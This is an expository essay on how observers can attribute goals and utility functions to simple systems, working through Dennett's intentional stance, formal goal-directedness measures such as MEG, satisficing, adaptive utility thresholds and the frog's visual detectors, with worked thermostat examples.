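Daniel Dennett judged attributions of goals by whether they help to predict behaviour, and he distinguished two ways to predict it. An observer who takes what he called the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its make-up and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the thing "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever those beliefs and desires make sensible.

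*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares three of his examples. Someone who supposed that a falling stone wants to reach the ground would have to explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola and not some other path, when Newton's laws already predict the parabola. A chess or go program is simpler to describe by its goal. The policy network in the go program AlphaGo contains a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. For the thermostat, the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

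AlphaGo's full program searches through possible continuations, but its policy network can play at a high level just by responding to the position on the board. A purely reactive system, such as one that only sorts stimuli, can therefore merit a description in terms of a goal, even if no part of it compares the results of different actions while it runs.

Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison of stances into a calculation. A "device" hypothesis maps what the system perceives directly to actions, and an "agent" hypothesis gives it a utility function that it mostly maximises, with occasional errors. Before seeing any behaviour, the observer gives each kind of hypothesis a probability of one half. Afterwards,

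P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g),

where M_g is the probability that the agent hypotheses gave to the observed actions, averaged over all of them, and M_d is the same for the devices.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle responds to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which gives 24 situations and 4²⁴ (more than 10¹⁴) possible rules. Described as an agent, its goal is to reach one of the four balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation overwhelmingly favoured a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, the odds were nearly 100,000 to 1 in favour of an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach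 and few simple rules would have led there.

The result depends heavily on which goals are on the list. One triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the calculation classified it as a device. Orseau and colleagues remark that one might have been tempted to say it wanted to avoid walls, but avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, so the calculation could not have identified it as the triangle's goal.

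In another trial the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Its moves were e²⁸ times as probable under the device hypotheses as under agents with a single fixed goal, but e³⁴ times as probable under agents that can change goals as under devices. So, compared with a device, the path is strong evidence against an agent with one lasting ranking and even stronger evidence for an agent whose ranking changes once.

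The difficulty with simplicity returns if an observer tries to include every possible device and goal. A perfect go player is easy to describe as a device if running time does not matter, since a short program can search every continuation and pick the best move. More generally, Orseau and colleagues note that under a prior that ignores running time, describing an agent as a device adds at most the fixed length of an interpreter program to the description. This addition matters less as observations accumulate.

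They therefore consider a prior that penalises slow programs. This creates the opposite problem, because the prior doesn't penalise the time that agent hypotheses spend planning, so everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest reducing the weight of a utility function of length ℓ bits from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ). The observer chooses any such correction, which fits their view that being an agent is relative to an observer.

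### Scoring a thermostat

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, keep Dennett's standard but do without the list of devices. They compare a goal's predictions with random guessing. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log 1/|dom(D)| ) ].

π is the system's actual behaviour, D is a decision, Pa_D is whatever directly influences that decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of available actions. Each π′ models how something pursuing U at a given level of competence would behave. The formula takes the model that predicts best, averages the logarithm of the probability it gave to the system's actual actions, and subtracts the score a random guess would get.

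For a single decision in situation s, the models have the form

π′(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β E[U | d′, s]).

When β is 0, all actions are equally likely. A large positive β makes the best action almost certain, and a large negative β does the same for the worst. The form comes from choosing the most random behaviour that achieves each level of expected utility, which avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its competence.

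In the paper's example, a mouse goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best model has β = log 2 and assigns probability 0.8 to the mouse going towards the cheese. The mouse's score is 0.19 in natural logarithms, compared with 0.69 for a mouse that always goes towards the cheese.

We can apply the same formula to a thermostat. Suppose a room starts the hour at 15 or 25 degrees with equal chance, and its temperature rises by 5 degrees with the heater on and falls by 5 with it off. The thermostat has its threshold at 20, so it heats the room at 15 and not at 25, and the room finishes at 20 either way. Let U be 1 if the room finishes at 20 and 0 otherwise. The model then gives the right action a probability of e^β / (e^β + 1). As β grows, this approaches 1, so its logarithm approaches 0 and the score approaches 0 − log ½ ≈ 0.693, the maximum for one decision between two actions.

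If the contact sticks and the thermostat does the wrong thing one time in ten, the best model has β = log 9. The average log probability is 0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1 = −0.325, and the score drops to 0.368.

Suppose that U is constant at 5. The model gives each action a probability of e^(5β) / (e^(5β) + e^(5β)), which is ½ for every β. The score is log ½ − log ½ = 0 for this thermostat and any other system, so the measure automatically gives no credit for one of the two trivial functions.

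It does not rule out the copying function. If U is 1 when the device follows its wiring and 0 otherwise, a large β again predicts every action, and the thermostat scores 0.693, as does a device that leaves the heater on permanently. To exclude such functions, MacDermott and colleagues let the observer choose which variables U depends on, leaving out the system's own actions. The table applies the formula to six devices, and in the last column U can be any function of whether the room ends up comfortable.

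| Device | Constant function | Copying function | Any function of comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working thermostat | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Thermostat that sticks one time in ten | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Thermostat with reversed wires | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Heater always on | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Working thermostat, heater without power | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |

The restriction separates the thermostat from the heater that is always on, which makes a room at 15 degrees comfortable and a room at 25 degrees uncomfortable. If we predict the heater's behaviour by supposing that it values comfort, we get one case right only by getting the other wrong, so we can do no better than guess. The thermostat without power also scores zero, because neither action changes how the room ends up. MacDermott and colleagues prove in general that a system has no goal-directedness towards anything it cannot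 affect.

The thermostat with reversed wires gets the maximum score because the measure does not distinguish moving the room towards a comfortable temperature from moving it away. The measure's inventors mention that behaviour that does worse than chance could be given a negative sign.

The score also depends on how finely the observer describes the outcome. Suppose U may depend on the final temperature (10, 20 or 30 degrees), not just on comfort. The heater that is always on now scores 0.69, because "hotter is better" predicts both of its responses. The other three fixed ways of responding to the two starting temperatures also score 0.69, so excluding the device's own actions no longer rules out any of the four.

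This is an instance of a theorem in the same paper. If a system influences a later variable only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high for the earlier variable. The theorem is useful because it means an observer need not look far into the future to detect a goal. Its drawback, as the thermostat example shows, is that a high score is easier to get for nearby, finely described variables.

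MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid world with a cliff and wind, where the reward was for reaching a goal square. For a policy that took a random wrong turn one time in ten, the true reward function scored 2.4, while a function fitted with a neural network, which could be any function of the squares, scored 26.1. The fitted function predicted the moves far better than the reward that the policy was mostly maximising. A high score under a flexible class of functions is therefore evidence that some goal describes the behaviour, but weak evidence about which one.

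They also made the goal easier by enlarging the target from one square to three. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 16.8, since success at an easy task is weaker evidence of pursuing a goal. The score for the fitted function hardly changed, because the policy still headed for the nearest target squares and a goal narrower than the true reward still predicted its behaviour well.

Another approach counts how many goals would lead to a behaviour. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares two ways to produce a behaviour. One is to draw a reward function at random and find a nearly optimal behaviour for it, and the other is to draw the behaviour itself at random. A behaviour is goal-directed to the extent that the first method is more likely than the second to produce it.

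A device can respond to our room in four fixed ways, one of which is how the working thermostat responds. Drawing behaviours at random produces that response a quarter of the time. Drawing random values for comfort and discomfort produces it whenever comfort gets the higher value, which is half the time, so the thermostat's ratio is 2. The heater that is always on has a ratio of 0. If the random rewards attach to each combination of temperature and action instead, all four responses are equally likely under both methods, and every ratio is 1. Here too, the choice of variables determines whether the test can tell the devices apart.

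Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio by training a classifier. On randomly generated problems with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether a behaviour stayed in the same state, which optimal behaviours tended not to do. They then trained another classifier on a language model's internal activity to tell whether its fine-tuning had used feedback on a few tokens or on all of them. That classifier also worked on a second dataset, but it detected a kind of training, which is linked to having goals only by analogy.

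### Reading beliefs into the mechanism

All of these tests use behaviour, but an observer who knows how the system works inside can also require its internal states to make sense as beliefs, as Biehl and Virgo (2022) do in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the chooser cannot see the true state of the world and has to infer it from noisy signals.

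The observer proposes such a problem, with its hidden states and rewards, and a map ψ from each internal state m of the machine to a probability distribution over the hidden states. The proposal must meet two conditions. When a signal arrives and the machine moves to a new internal state, the new state's distribution must be the Bayesian update of the old one on that signal. The machine's output must also be the best action for someone with those beliefs, so output(m) = π*(ψ(m)), where π* is the optimal policy.

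Their example is close to a thermostat. The machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which one of two formulas updates depending on the signal received. The machine produces one output if the number is below 0.1188 and another if it is 0.1188 or higher. The number behaves exactly like the probability that the world is in the first of two hidden states, although someone who saw only the formulas would have no reason to think of beliefs. The threshold is also the correct one for a known decision problem. The final step, from internal state to action, only sorts numbers into two categories, but the machine as a whole still passes the test.

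But a version of the copying function also passes. Take any machine whose next state depends only on its present state and input. Suppose it believes the outside world is an exact duplicate of itself, which receives the same inputs and moves through the same states. The machine then always knows the hidden state, and its beliefs update correctly. If the reward is 1 for producing the output that the machine produces in that state, and 0 otherwise, both conditions hold. The test allows this because, as Biehl and Virgo stress, it requires beliefs to be consistent but not true.

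McGregor and colleagues reach a similar result using outward behaviour alone. They represent a goal and a set of beliefs together as an imaginary environment that sometimes sends a success signal the system cannot see. A system fits the description if it maximises the chance that success occurs at least once. Every system fits some such description. If the system is deterministic, an observer can always suppose it believes that its first departure from its actual behaviour would make success impossible from then on. McGregor and colleagues doubt that this supposition is often useful, and they acknowledge as a limitation that their framework has no way to rank attributions. They suggest that limits on memory and computation might provide one.

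Their framework also shows how closely attributed goals and beliefs depend on each other. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding at once and entering environment X. Otherwise it enters environment Y, and it can't tell which one it is in. Action A would bring a second success in X, while action B would bring a first success in Y. Only one success counts, so B is always the best choice. An observer who looked only at the system's choices could conclude that it was certain of being in Y, although it is nine times as likely to be in X.

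Memory limits also make it harder to attribute beliefs to a system. In the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver has to choose at junctions without remembering which ones they have passed, and the best policy is to choose at random. McGregor and colleagues prove that no belief attributed to such a driver can update in the required way. Many systems that only sort stimuli have no memory, so even when they behave as well as possible without it, an observer may be unable to describe their behaviour as the result of beliefs that change sensibly over time.

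### Changing the conditions

An observer can also change the system's surroundings and see whether the goal still predicts what it does. Suppose a workman replaces the thermostat's heater with a cooler but leaves the wiring alone. At 15 degrees the thermostat now switches on the cooler, and the room falls to 10. At 25 it leaves the cooler off, and the sun warms the room to 30. The score for comfort is still 0.69, because the measure doesn't distinguish seeking from avoiding, but the utility function that predicts the behaviour now ranks discomfort above comfort. A system that pursued comfort would have reversed its response once it had a chance to learn what the new machine did. The copying function for the wiring still predicts the behaviour without modification, which suggests that it was the better description all along.

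MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the conditions in which someone observes the system. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move takes them into different parts of the environment. They suggest that true goals might still predict behaviour when conditions change, while spurious ones fail. Zachary Kenton and others had earlier used such changes to define an agent, as a system that adapts when the workings of its environment change. MacDermott and colleagues object that this definition needs someone to label which variables count as workings, and that whether the mouse with the cheese is an agent depends on those labels.

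The observer also has to decide which changes are fair. Someone who didn't know about the new cooler would also turn it on in a cold room, at least once, and nobody would conclude that they liked being cold. The test is informative when the system has had a chance to detect the change. A simple thermostat fails even then, because it can't store what it detects.

### What the tests take for granted

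The table compares what each test assumes about the system's boundary, its ranking of the options and an inner part that compares them. The tests differ most in how they arrive at the boundary.

| Test | Boundary | Ranking | Inner comparer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Given in advance | One goal at a time, which may change | Not required |
| Oesterheld | None; every finite set of cells is a candidate | One function for each structure, with probabilities for each possibility | Not required, but imagines a chooser outside |
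| MacDermott and colleagues | Set by the observer's choice of decisions | One function of the chosen variables | Not required |
| Xu and Rivera | Given in advance | One reward function | Not required |
| Biehl and Virgo | Given in advance, with the internal states | One reward function | Not required, but internal states must track beliefs |
| McGregor and colleagues | Given in advance | One goal, combined with beliefs | Not required |

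None of these tests checks for something inside the system that compares options, because each only checks whether the system acts as a maximiser would, however it arrives at its actions. Even Biehl and Virgo, who examine the system's internal states, require only a state that carries the right information and an output that matches the maximiser's action.

The formula for MEG sums over a set of decisions that the observer chooses. Take two working thermostats in different cities, and let U be the number of rooms that end up comfortable. The pair scores 1.39, the maximum for two decisions, although no signal passes between them. If one thermostat has reversed wires, the pair gets the same score under a function that values comfort in one city and discomfort in the other. A maximum score for a collection of parts is therefore no evidence that the parts form one agent.

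Oesterheld considers every possible boundary rather than choosing one. In a house with a heater and an air conditioner, he would assign separate probabilities over utility functions to the heater, the air conditioner, the two together, and the left half of either. He relies on the constant utility function to account for the meaningless combinations.

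## How can a system that only sorts stimuli rank its options?

If a system's actions depend only on the category of each stimulus, its behaviour cannot reveal a preference between two stimuli in the same category. With a thermostat set to 20°C, for example, we could swap 19.9°C for −5°C in any experiment and record the same result. No observation can support or refute a utility function that ranks 19.9°C above −5°C if the system never has to choose between them. If it does have to choose, the function predicts that it will always choose 19.9°C, but a system that has only the category to go on will choose at random or by something unrelated, such as which option is on the left.

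Any ranking must therefore hold between categories, and whether there is one depends on what the system does with them.

### Reflexes and strengths

A small machine with one light sensor might sort light into dark, dim and bright, and crawl in the dark, stop in dim light and spin in bright light. It has one reflex for each category and never faces two options at once, so its behaviour doesn't show whether bright ranks above or below dim. Three categories can be ranked in six strict orders, and the machine's behaviour fits all six equally well.

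With a sensor on each side, the machine can rank its options. Each sensor pulls the machine towards its own side, with a strength of 0 for dark, 1 for dim and 2 for bright. If the light is bright on the left and dim on the right, the machine turns left. An observer who tests every pair will find that bright ranks above dim and dim above dark. This order has to be transitive because each category produces the same pull whatever is on the other side. Each sensor responds only to its own side, and the machine turns according to the difference between the two pulls, so no part of it surveys the options.

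A machine could also have a separate rule for each pair of options, like the switches described earlier, but those rules give a consistent order only if something sets them consistently. Robson's *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001) gives a reason to expect strengths instead. N options form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and the rule for each pair takes d units of resources. A machine could instead give each option a utility, which takes c units per option, and use a mechanism that picks the higher utility, which takes a fixed C units. The total is then C + cN. If c and d are both 1 and C is 20, both designs take 28 units for eight options. For twenty options, the rules take 190 units, while the utilities and the mechanism take 40.

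Assigning a utility to each option takes much less work than covering every pair only when there are many options. With three categories, there are three utilities to assign and three pairs to cover, so a system that sorts coarsely has little to gain from using utilities.

Robson also thinks that utilities help an organism deal with new situations. The machine with two sensors, for example, would respond sensibly the first time it met a bright lamp beside a dark corner. Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's account of how humans evolved utility functions ignores relevant ideas from other evolutionary work. These include modules, which are mechanisms specialised for one kind of problem, and "fast and frugal" heuristics, which are simple rules that need little information. If an animal has one module for food and another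 for mates, each might contain strengths for its own options, with none that apply to both food and mates.

### Fixed boundaries and noticeable differences

If a system sorts stimuli into fixed, ordered categories and always chooses the option in the higher category, its utility function is a step function. We can write it as u(s) = g(c(s)), where c(s) is the stimulus's category and g gives higher categories higher numbers. The function is flat within a category and jumps at each boundary. Two stimuli tie exactly when they share a category, so if A ties with B and B ties with C, A also ties with C.

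Another common reason people fail to tell things apart is that the things are too similar. In the standard example, a person prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. We line up 401 cups, starting at one cube and adding a hundredth of a cube each time. The person cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, but prefers the first cup to the last. No ordinary utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give all 401 cups the same number and also give the first a higher number than the last.

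Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, set out axioms for preferences of this kind. He showed that these axioms are substantially equivalent to a utility function with a just-noticeable difference, the smallest change in utility that the chooser can detect. In the simplest case this difference is a constant δ, and A ranks above B only if u(A) is greater than u(B) + δ. Preferences with this structure form a semiorder.

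For three options worth 0, 0.6 and 1.2, the table compares a system with a fixed boundary at 1 to one with a just-noticeable difference of 1.

| Options | Fixed boundary at 1 | Just-noticeable difference of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.6 | Tie | Tie |
| 0.6 and 1.2 | 1.2 ranks higher | Tie |
| 0 and 1.2 | 1.2 ranks higher | 1.2 ranks higher |

Utilities of 0, 0 and 1 fit everything in the middle column. No utilities fit the last column, since the two ties would make all three options equal.

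Attributing a semiorder to a system still rules out many patterns of behaviour. If A beats B and C beats D, then either A beats D or C beats B, because whichever of A and C has the higher utility must beat both B and D. And if A beats B and B beats C, no fourth option can tie with both A and C, because their utilities are more than 2δ apart and a tie requires a difference of at most δ.

Jamison and Lau (1973), in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, point out that the usual assumption about preferences, which makes ties transitive, implies virtually perfect powers of discrimination. The staircase ignores most differences, but it still requires perfect discrimination at the boundary, where 0.999 and 1.001 must always go into different categories. A real sensor is a little noisy and would sometimes misplace one of them, so the system's choices near a boundary would be probabilistic.

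A system with fixed boundaries sorts each option and then compares the results, while a system with a just-noticeable difference compares the options and then sorts the difference into "clearly more", "clearly less" and "too close to call". A machine can do both. Suppose our machine has stiff steering and turns only if the two pulls differ by at least 2. Given bright light on one side and dark on the other, it will turn towards the bright side, but it will go straight on between bright and dim, and between dim and dark. So sorting stimuli into fixed categories guarantees transitive ties only if the system also acts on every difference between categories.

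The two kinds of system lose out in different ways when they trade. Suppose each starts with the option worth 1.2 and accepts any swap between options it ranks equally. The system with a just-noticeable difference will swap 1.2 for 0.6, swap 0.6 for 0, and then pay to get 1.2 back. The system with a fixed boundary will refuse the first swap. If it starts with 0.99, however, it will swap that for 0 and never pay to get it back. It ranks 0.99 and 0 equally, so only someone who can measure the quantity more finely would say it has lost anything.

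### Good enough

The simplest utility function that ranks options has only two values, and Herbert Simon based a theory of human choice on it in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He thought there was no evidence that people facing complex choices do the calculations classical theory requires. He suggested that they often divide outcomes into "satisfactory", with a payoff of 1, and "unsatisfactory", with a payoff of 0, and take the first satisfactory option they find, which is now called satisficing.

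Simon's main example is somebody selling a house who will accept $15,000. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, but any sensible seller would rather have $25,000. Simon responds that offers often come one at a time, so the seller may never have both to choose from. He adds that using only two payoffs, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, may be a good enough approximation if each extra dollar matters less to the seller than the last.

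Satisficing can also save a lot of work. A chess player who looks for a clearly winning position rather than the best move can ignore most possible continuations. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, could be played in about 10²⁴ ways, but he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each position.

Suppose a seller accepts the first offer above a threshold, and offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both above it. The seller will take whichever comes first. Either choice is consistent with a one-step utility function, because it gives both prices the same utility. Some ants appear to choose nest sites by a similar threshold rule.

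The step may move, however. Simon calls the boundary an aspiration level and suggests that it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. If the seller's level rises to $18,000, the prices $16,000 and $25,000 no longer tie. Anyone who fitted one utility function to the whole period would find that the seller treated these two prices as equal before the rise and unequal after it.

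Simon also worked out that an ideal seller would set the boundary, the lowest acceptable price today, at what they can expect to get by waiting. Suppose each day's offer is $10,000 or $20,000 with equal chance, and the house must sell by the third day. The seller expects $15,000 on day three, so that is the boundary on day two. On day two, the seller would therefore accept $20,000 but turn down $10,000 and wait for the expected $15,000. These two outcomes are equally likely and average $17,500, so that is the boundary on day one. This calculation requires the probabilities of all future offers. A seller who doesn't know them can start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in, which Simon thought was the kind of rationality people actually manage.

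Many choices involve several goals. A job has a salary, a climate and a degree of prestige, and a person may have no common measure for them. Simon's rule counts a job as satisfactory if each of these reaches its own minimum. A utility function can represent this rule trivially by assigning 1 to jobs that meet every minimum and 0 to the rest. But it contains no rate of exchange between salary and climate, so no salary can make up for a climate below the minimum.

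Simon applied the same mathematics to a group decision, where each goal belongs to a different member. A plan is satisfactory if it gives every member enough. The formula is the same whether one person has three goals or three people have one each, so an observer can't tell how many choosers are in a system just by finding that it follows this rule.

In 1956 Simon extended his approach to an organism with several needs, and argued that it could survive without a utility function. Suppose an animal has a store of food and a store of water, each with an alarm that goes off when the store runs low. The animal refills whichever store's alarm went off first, then turns to the other. If neither search ever takes more than three hours, the animal refills each store within six hours of its alarm, three for the other search and three for its own. If each store lasts seven hours after its alarm, the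 animal always survives, and being able to weigh hunger against thirst would not help it live longer.

This animal can have the same levels of hunger and thirst on two occasions, yet look for food on one and water on the other because a different alarm went off first. No utility function that depends only on its food and water stores explains both choices, unless food and water tie. An observer could include the order of the alarms in the options, but that kind of redescription weakens the claim. In a harsher environment, where a search can take six hours, following the order of the alarms could kill the animal, so a common measure of urgency would be useful.

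### Where to put the thresholds

If a system has only a few categories, the boundaries between them should separate the options it actually meets. Robson compares this to setting the range on a voltmeter. If the range is too high for the voltage, the needle doesn't move, and if it is too low, the needle jumps to the top of the scale.

In his model, an individual chooses between two options whose values are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Let F(x) be the probability that a value is no greater than x. The individual can tell only whether each value is above or below a threshold c. If the values are on opposite sides, it picks the higher one. If they are on the same side, it picks at random and is wrong half the time. The probability of error is therefore

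½F(c)² + ½(1 − F(c))².

The probability of error is smallest when F(c) = ½, so the threshold should be at the median, and the individual then makes a mistake one time in four. With the threshold at the lower quartile, the probability of error would be ½(1/16 + 9/16) = 5/16.

With N thresholds, there are N + 1 categories. If pᵢ is the probability that a value falls in category i, the probability of error is

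½(p₁² + p₂² + … + p_{N+1}²).

The probabilities add up to 1. If two of them have different values p and q, replacing both with their average reduces the sum of squares by (p − q)²/2. The sum is therefore smallest when all the categories are equally likely, with a probability of 1/(N + 1) each, and the probability of error is

½ × (N + 1) × 1/(N + 1)² = 1/(2(N + 1)).

This gives 1/4 for one threshold, 1/8 for three and 1/20 for nine. If each extra threshold carries some penalty, the best number of thresholds is finite. As that penalty approaches zero, the best number grows without limit and mistakes disappear.

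If the staircase has very many steps of equal height, it approaches F. A utility of 0.7 then means that an option is better than 70% of those that come along. The function is steepest where options are most common, because fine distinctions are most often useful there.

Robson treats this utility as cardinal because he takes its levels to be amounts of pleasure. But the choices in his model reveal only an order, so an observer could infer where the steps are but not how high they are.

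### Adjusting thresholds without an overseer

A system would have to know F to put its thresholds in the right places directly, and a simple organism presumably doesn't know it. Robson, Whitehead and Robalino (2022), in *Adaptive Cardinal Utility*, found a rule that doesn't require this knowledge. Whenever a value lands between two thresholds, both move one small step towards each other. The two ends of the scale stay fixed.

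Each threshold therefore moves up when a value lands in the category just above it, and down when one lands in the category just below. Suppose there is one threshold, at 0.3, and values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Seven values in ten land above the threshold, so it drifts up until it reaches 0.5, where it is equally likely to move up or down. With more thresholds, the movements balance only when all categories are equally likely, which is the best arrangement. Robson and colleagues prove that as the steps get smaller, the thresholds spend nearly all their time close to these positions.

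No part of this system needs information about F or has to keep track of all the thresholds. Each threshold responds only to values that land next to it, yet together they end up where a designer who knew F would have put them. A well-arranged set of categories is therefore not evidence that the system contains an overseer. *An Adapting Threshold Model of Utility*, an earlier version of this work by Robson and Whitehead, compares the process to visual adaptation and suggests that similar neural circuits might carry it out. The proof does not depend on this conjecture about brains.

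Robson and colleagues simulated nine thresholds over 100,000 periods. For the first 20,000, values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. After that they were mostly high, with F(x) = x⁵. When the distribution changed, the thresholds were still at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, so by the formula above the probability of error rose from 5% to about 14%. The thresholds then moved up until the categories were about equally likely again. The best position for the lowest threshold was now about 0.63, so a value of 0.5, which used to be in the middle of the scale, now had the lowest possible utility.

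Large steps let the thresholds adapt quickly but keep them jumping around the best positions, while small steps are slower but more precise. Robson and colleagues suggest that the best step size depends on how often circumstances change, and that this may be why people take years to get used to living somewhere new but adjust quickly to a poker game with tiny stakes.

If the thresholds move, the utility function changes too, but an observer who combined the choices from before and after the change could still describe them with one ranking, in which larger values are better, plus some mistakes. This is possible because a larger value is never in a lower category, so the system never reliably chooses the smaller value, wherever the thresholds are. In the simulation, a system would reliably choose 0.55 over 0.35 before the change. Afterwards, both are in the lowest category and it chooses between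 them at random.

A system that judges whole sequences by their average utility will sometimes pick the worse one, even though it never reliably picks the worse of two single rewards. Its thresholds lag behind changes in the rewards, so each reward lands in a higher category than it would in stable conditions when rewards are rising, and in a lower one when they are falling. Robson and colleagues show that a rising sequence can therefore produce more utility on average than a falling sequence whose rewards are better overall.

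Some evidence suggests that animals judge rewards relative to what they are used to. Robson cites a 1949 experiment by David Zeaman, in which rats switched from a small reward to a large one ran faster than if they had always received the large one. Rats switched from large to small ran more slowly than if they had always received the small one. Robson acknowledges that other models of habit could also explain this, and that experiments might not easily tell them apart. Robson and Robalino's more recent survey, *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (2025), still presents adaptive utility as one of two main approaches to the biological origins of preferences.

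### When some mistakes cost more than others

Counting errors treats every mistake as equally bad. If what matters is the expected value of the chosen option, a single threshold should be at the mean of the distribution instead of the median. Let μ be the mean and f the probability density of the values. A random choice between the two options has an expected value of μ. With a threshold at c, the expected value becomes

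μ + ∫ (x − μ) f(x) dx, taken over all x above c.

Values above the mean add to the integral and values below it subtract from it. Starting at c = μ includes all the values that add and none that subtract, so no other threshold gives a larger integral.

Suppose each option is worth 1, 2, 3 or 10 with equal chance. With a threshold at the median, 2.5, the system picks the worse option 2 times in 16 and gets 5.25 on average. With a threshold at the mean, 4, it picks the worse option 3 times in 16 but gets 5.5 on average. It makes more mistakes because it can no longer tell 3 from 1 or 2, but it always picks a 10 when one is available.

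With several thresholds, each should be at the mean of the values between its two neighbours. Netzer (2009), in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk*, showed that utility should then be steepest where choices are frequent and mistakes lose a lot of value. When there are many thresholds, their density should be proportional to f^(2/3), where f is the probability density of the values. If values are eight times as common in one region as in another, the system should have four times as many thresholds per unit of length there. If only the number of errors mattered, it should have eight times as many. Where values are rare, thresholds are far apart, so the few mistakes there tend to be large.

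The local rule also needs to change. The two thresholds on either side of the value now each move with a probability equal to the square root of the distance between them, on a scale of 0 to 1. A wide category is therefore more likely than a narrow one to shrink when a value lands in it. Robson and colleagues prove that this is approximately optimal when there are many thresholds. It can't be exactly optimal, because the system registers only which category a value fell in, not where in that category. That is enough to find a median but not a mean. If the values have a median of 0.5 and a mean of 0.6, a rule of this kind will leave a single threshold at 0.5.

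With many thresholds, the loss is small under either criterion. If values are evenly spread and there are nine thresholds, the system picks the worse option one time in twenty, but the two options are then so close in value that the average loss over all choices is only 1/600 of the full range.

A utility function with a single step can also be the best response to a just-noticeable difference. Robson and colleagues describe a model by Luis Rayo and Gary Becker in which individuals can't distinguish between choices whose expected utilities differ by less than a certain amount. Under some simplifying assumptions, the best utility function jumps from 0 to 1 at the highest expected income the individual could achieve. This resembles Simon's division into unsatisfactory and satisfactory, with that income as the aspiration level.

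All these results depend on a standard for what counts as a mistake. In the biological models the standard is fitness, which natural selection favours even if the system itself does not represent it. An observer who knew the distribution of options could sometimes infer the standard from the thresholds. In the example with values of 1, 2, 3 and 10, a threshold at 2.5 would suggest that only the number of errors mattered, and a threshold at 4 that their size mattered too.

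## Whose utility is it, and what is it about?

If a system only sorts stimuli, it may be unclear what its ranking is about and what counts as a mistake. Suppose an animal reliably chooses one kind of thing over another. Its utility function could be about the patterns at its sensors, the objects that cause those patterns, or the benefits those objects bring. Philosophers often settle this by asking what the animal's sensors evolved to detect, but then the utility may seem to belong to natural selection instead of the animal.

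### What the frog responds to

Philosophers usually discuss this problem using the frog. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reports that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that does not move. It chooses food only by size and movement, so it will leap at any small moving object, including a bit of meat on a string.

To find out what the eye sends to the brain, they held frogs still in front of a metal hemisphere and used magnets to slide objects around its inner surface while recording from single fibres in the optic nerve. One group of fibres responded to sharp edges, another to small objects with curved boundaries, a third to moving edges and a fourth to dimming.

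The fibres that responded to small curved objects were the most selective. A fibre covering a patch of the visual field about 7 degrees wide did not respond to a dark square 8 degrees across when it entered edge first, but responded well when it entered corner first. The fibres also did not respond when the experimenters waved a large colour photograph of flowers and grass. They responded strongly when the experimenters moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when the object was fixed to the photograph and both moved together. Lettvin and his colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

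The recordings don't fully support that name. The frogs could not hunt during the experiment, so the recordings don't show that these fibres trigger the snap. The strength of the fibres' response also varies with the object's shape and size, so the sorting into two categories happens only when the frog snaps or doesn't. But the frog's hunting fits the description of a discretising system fairly well, since the frog responds the same way to a moving pellet and a moving fly of the same size.

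### Fly, food or small dark thing

Suppose we give the frog a utility function that assigns 1 to a successful snap. Success could mean catching a fly, catching food, or catching something small, dark and moving, and we may not be able to tell which from the frog's behaviour in a pond. Suppose food is worth 1, each snap reduces utility by 0.1, and four out of five small moving things are edible. A frog that values food but can't recognise it then has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 per snap. It will snap at everything of the right size, just like a frog that values small moving things for themselves, and it should continue until fewer than one in ten are edible.

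The three functions differ in which snaps they count as mistakes.

| What the frog snaps at | If success means a small, dark, moving thing | If success means food | If success means a fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moving fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A small edible beetle, moving | Correct | Correct | Mistake |
| A moving pellet | Correct | Mistake | Mistake |
| The experimenter's hand | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |

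The case in the last row has been observed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

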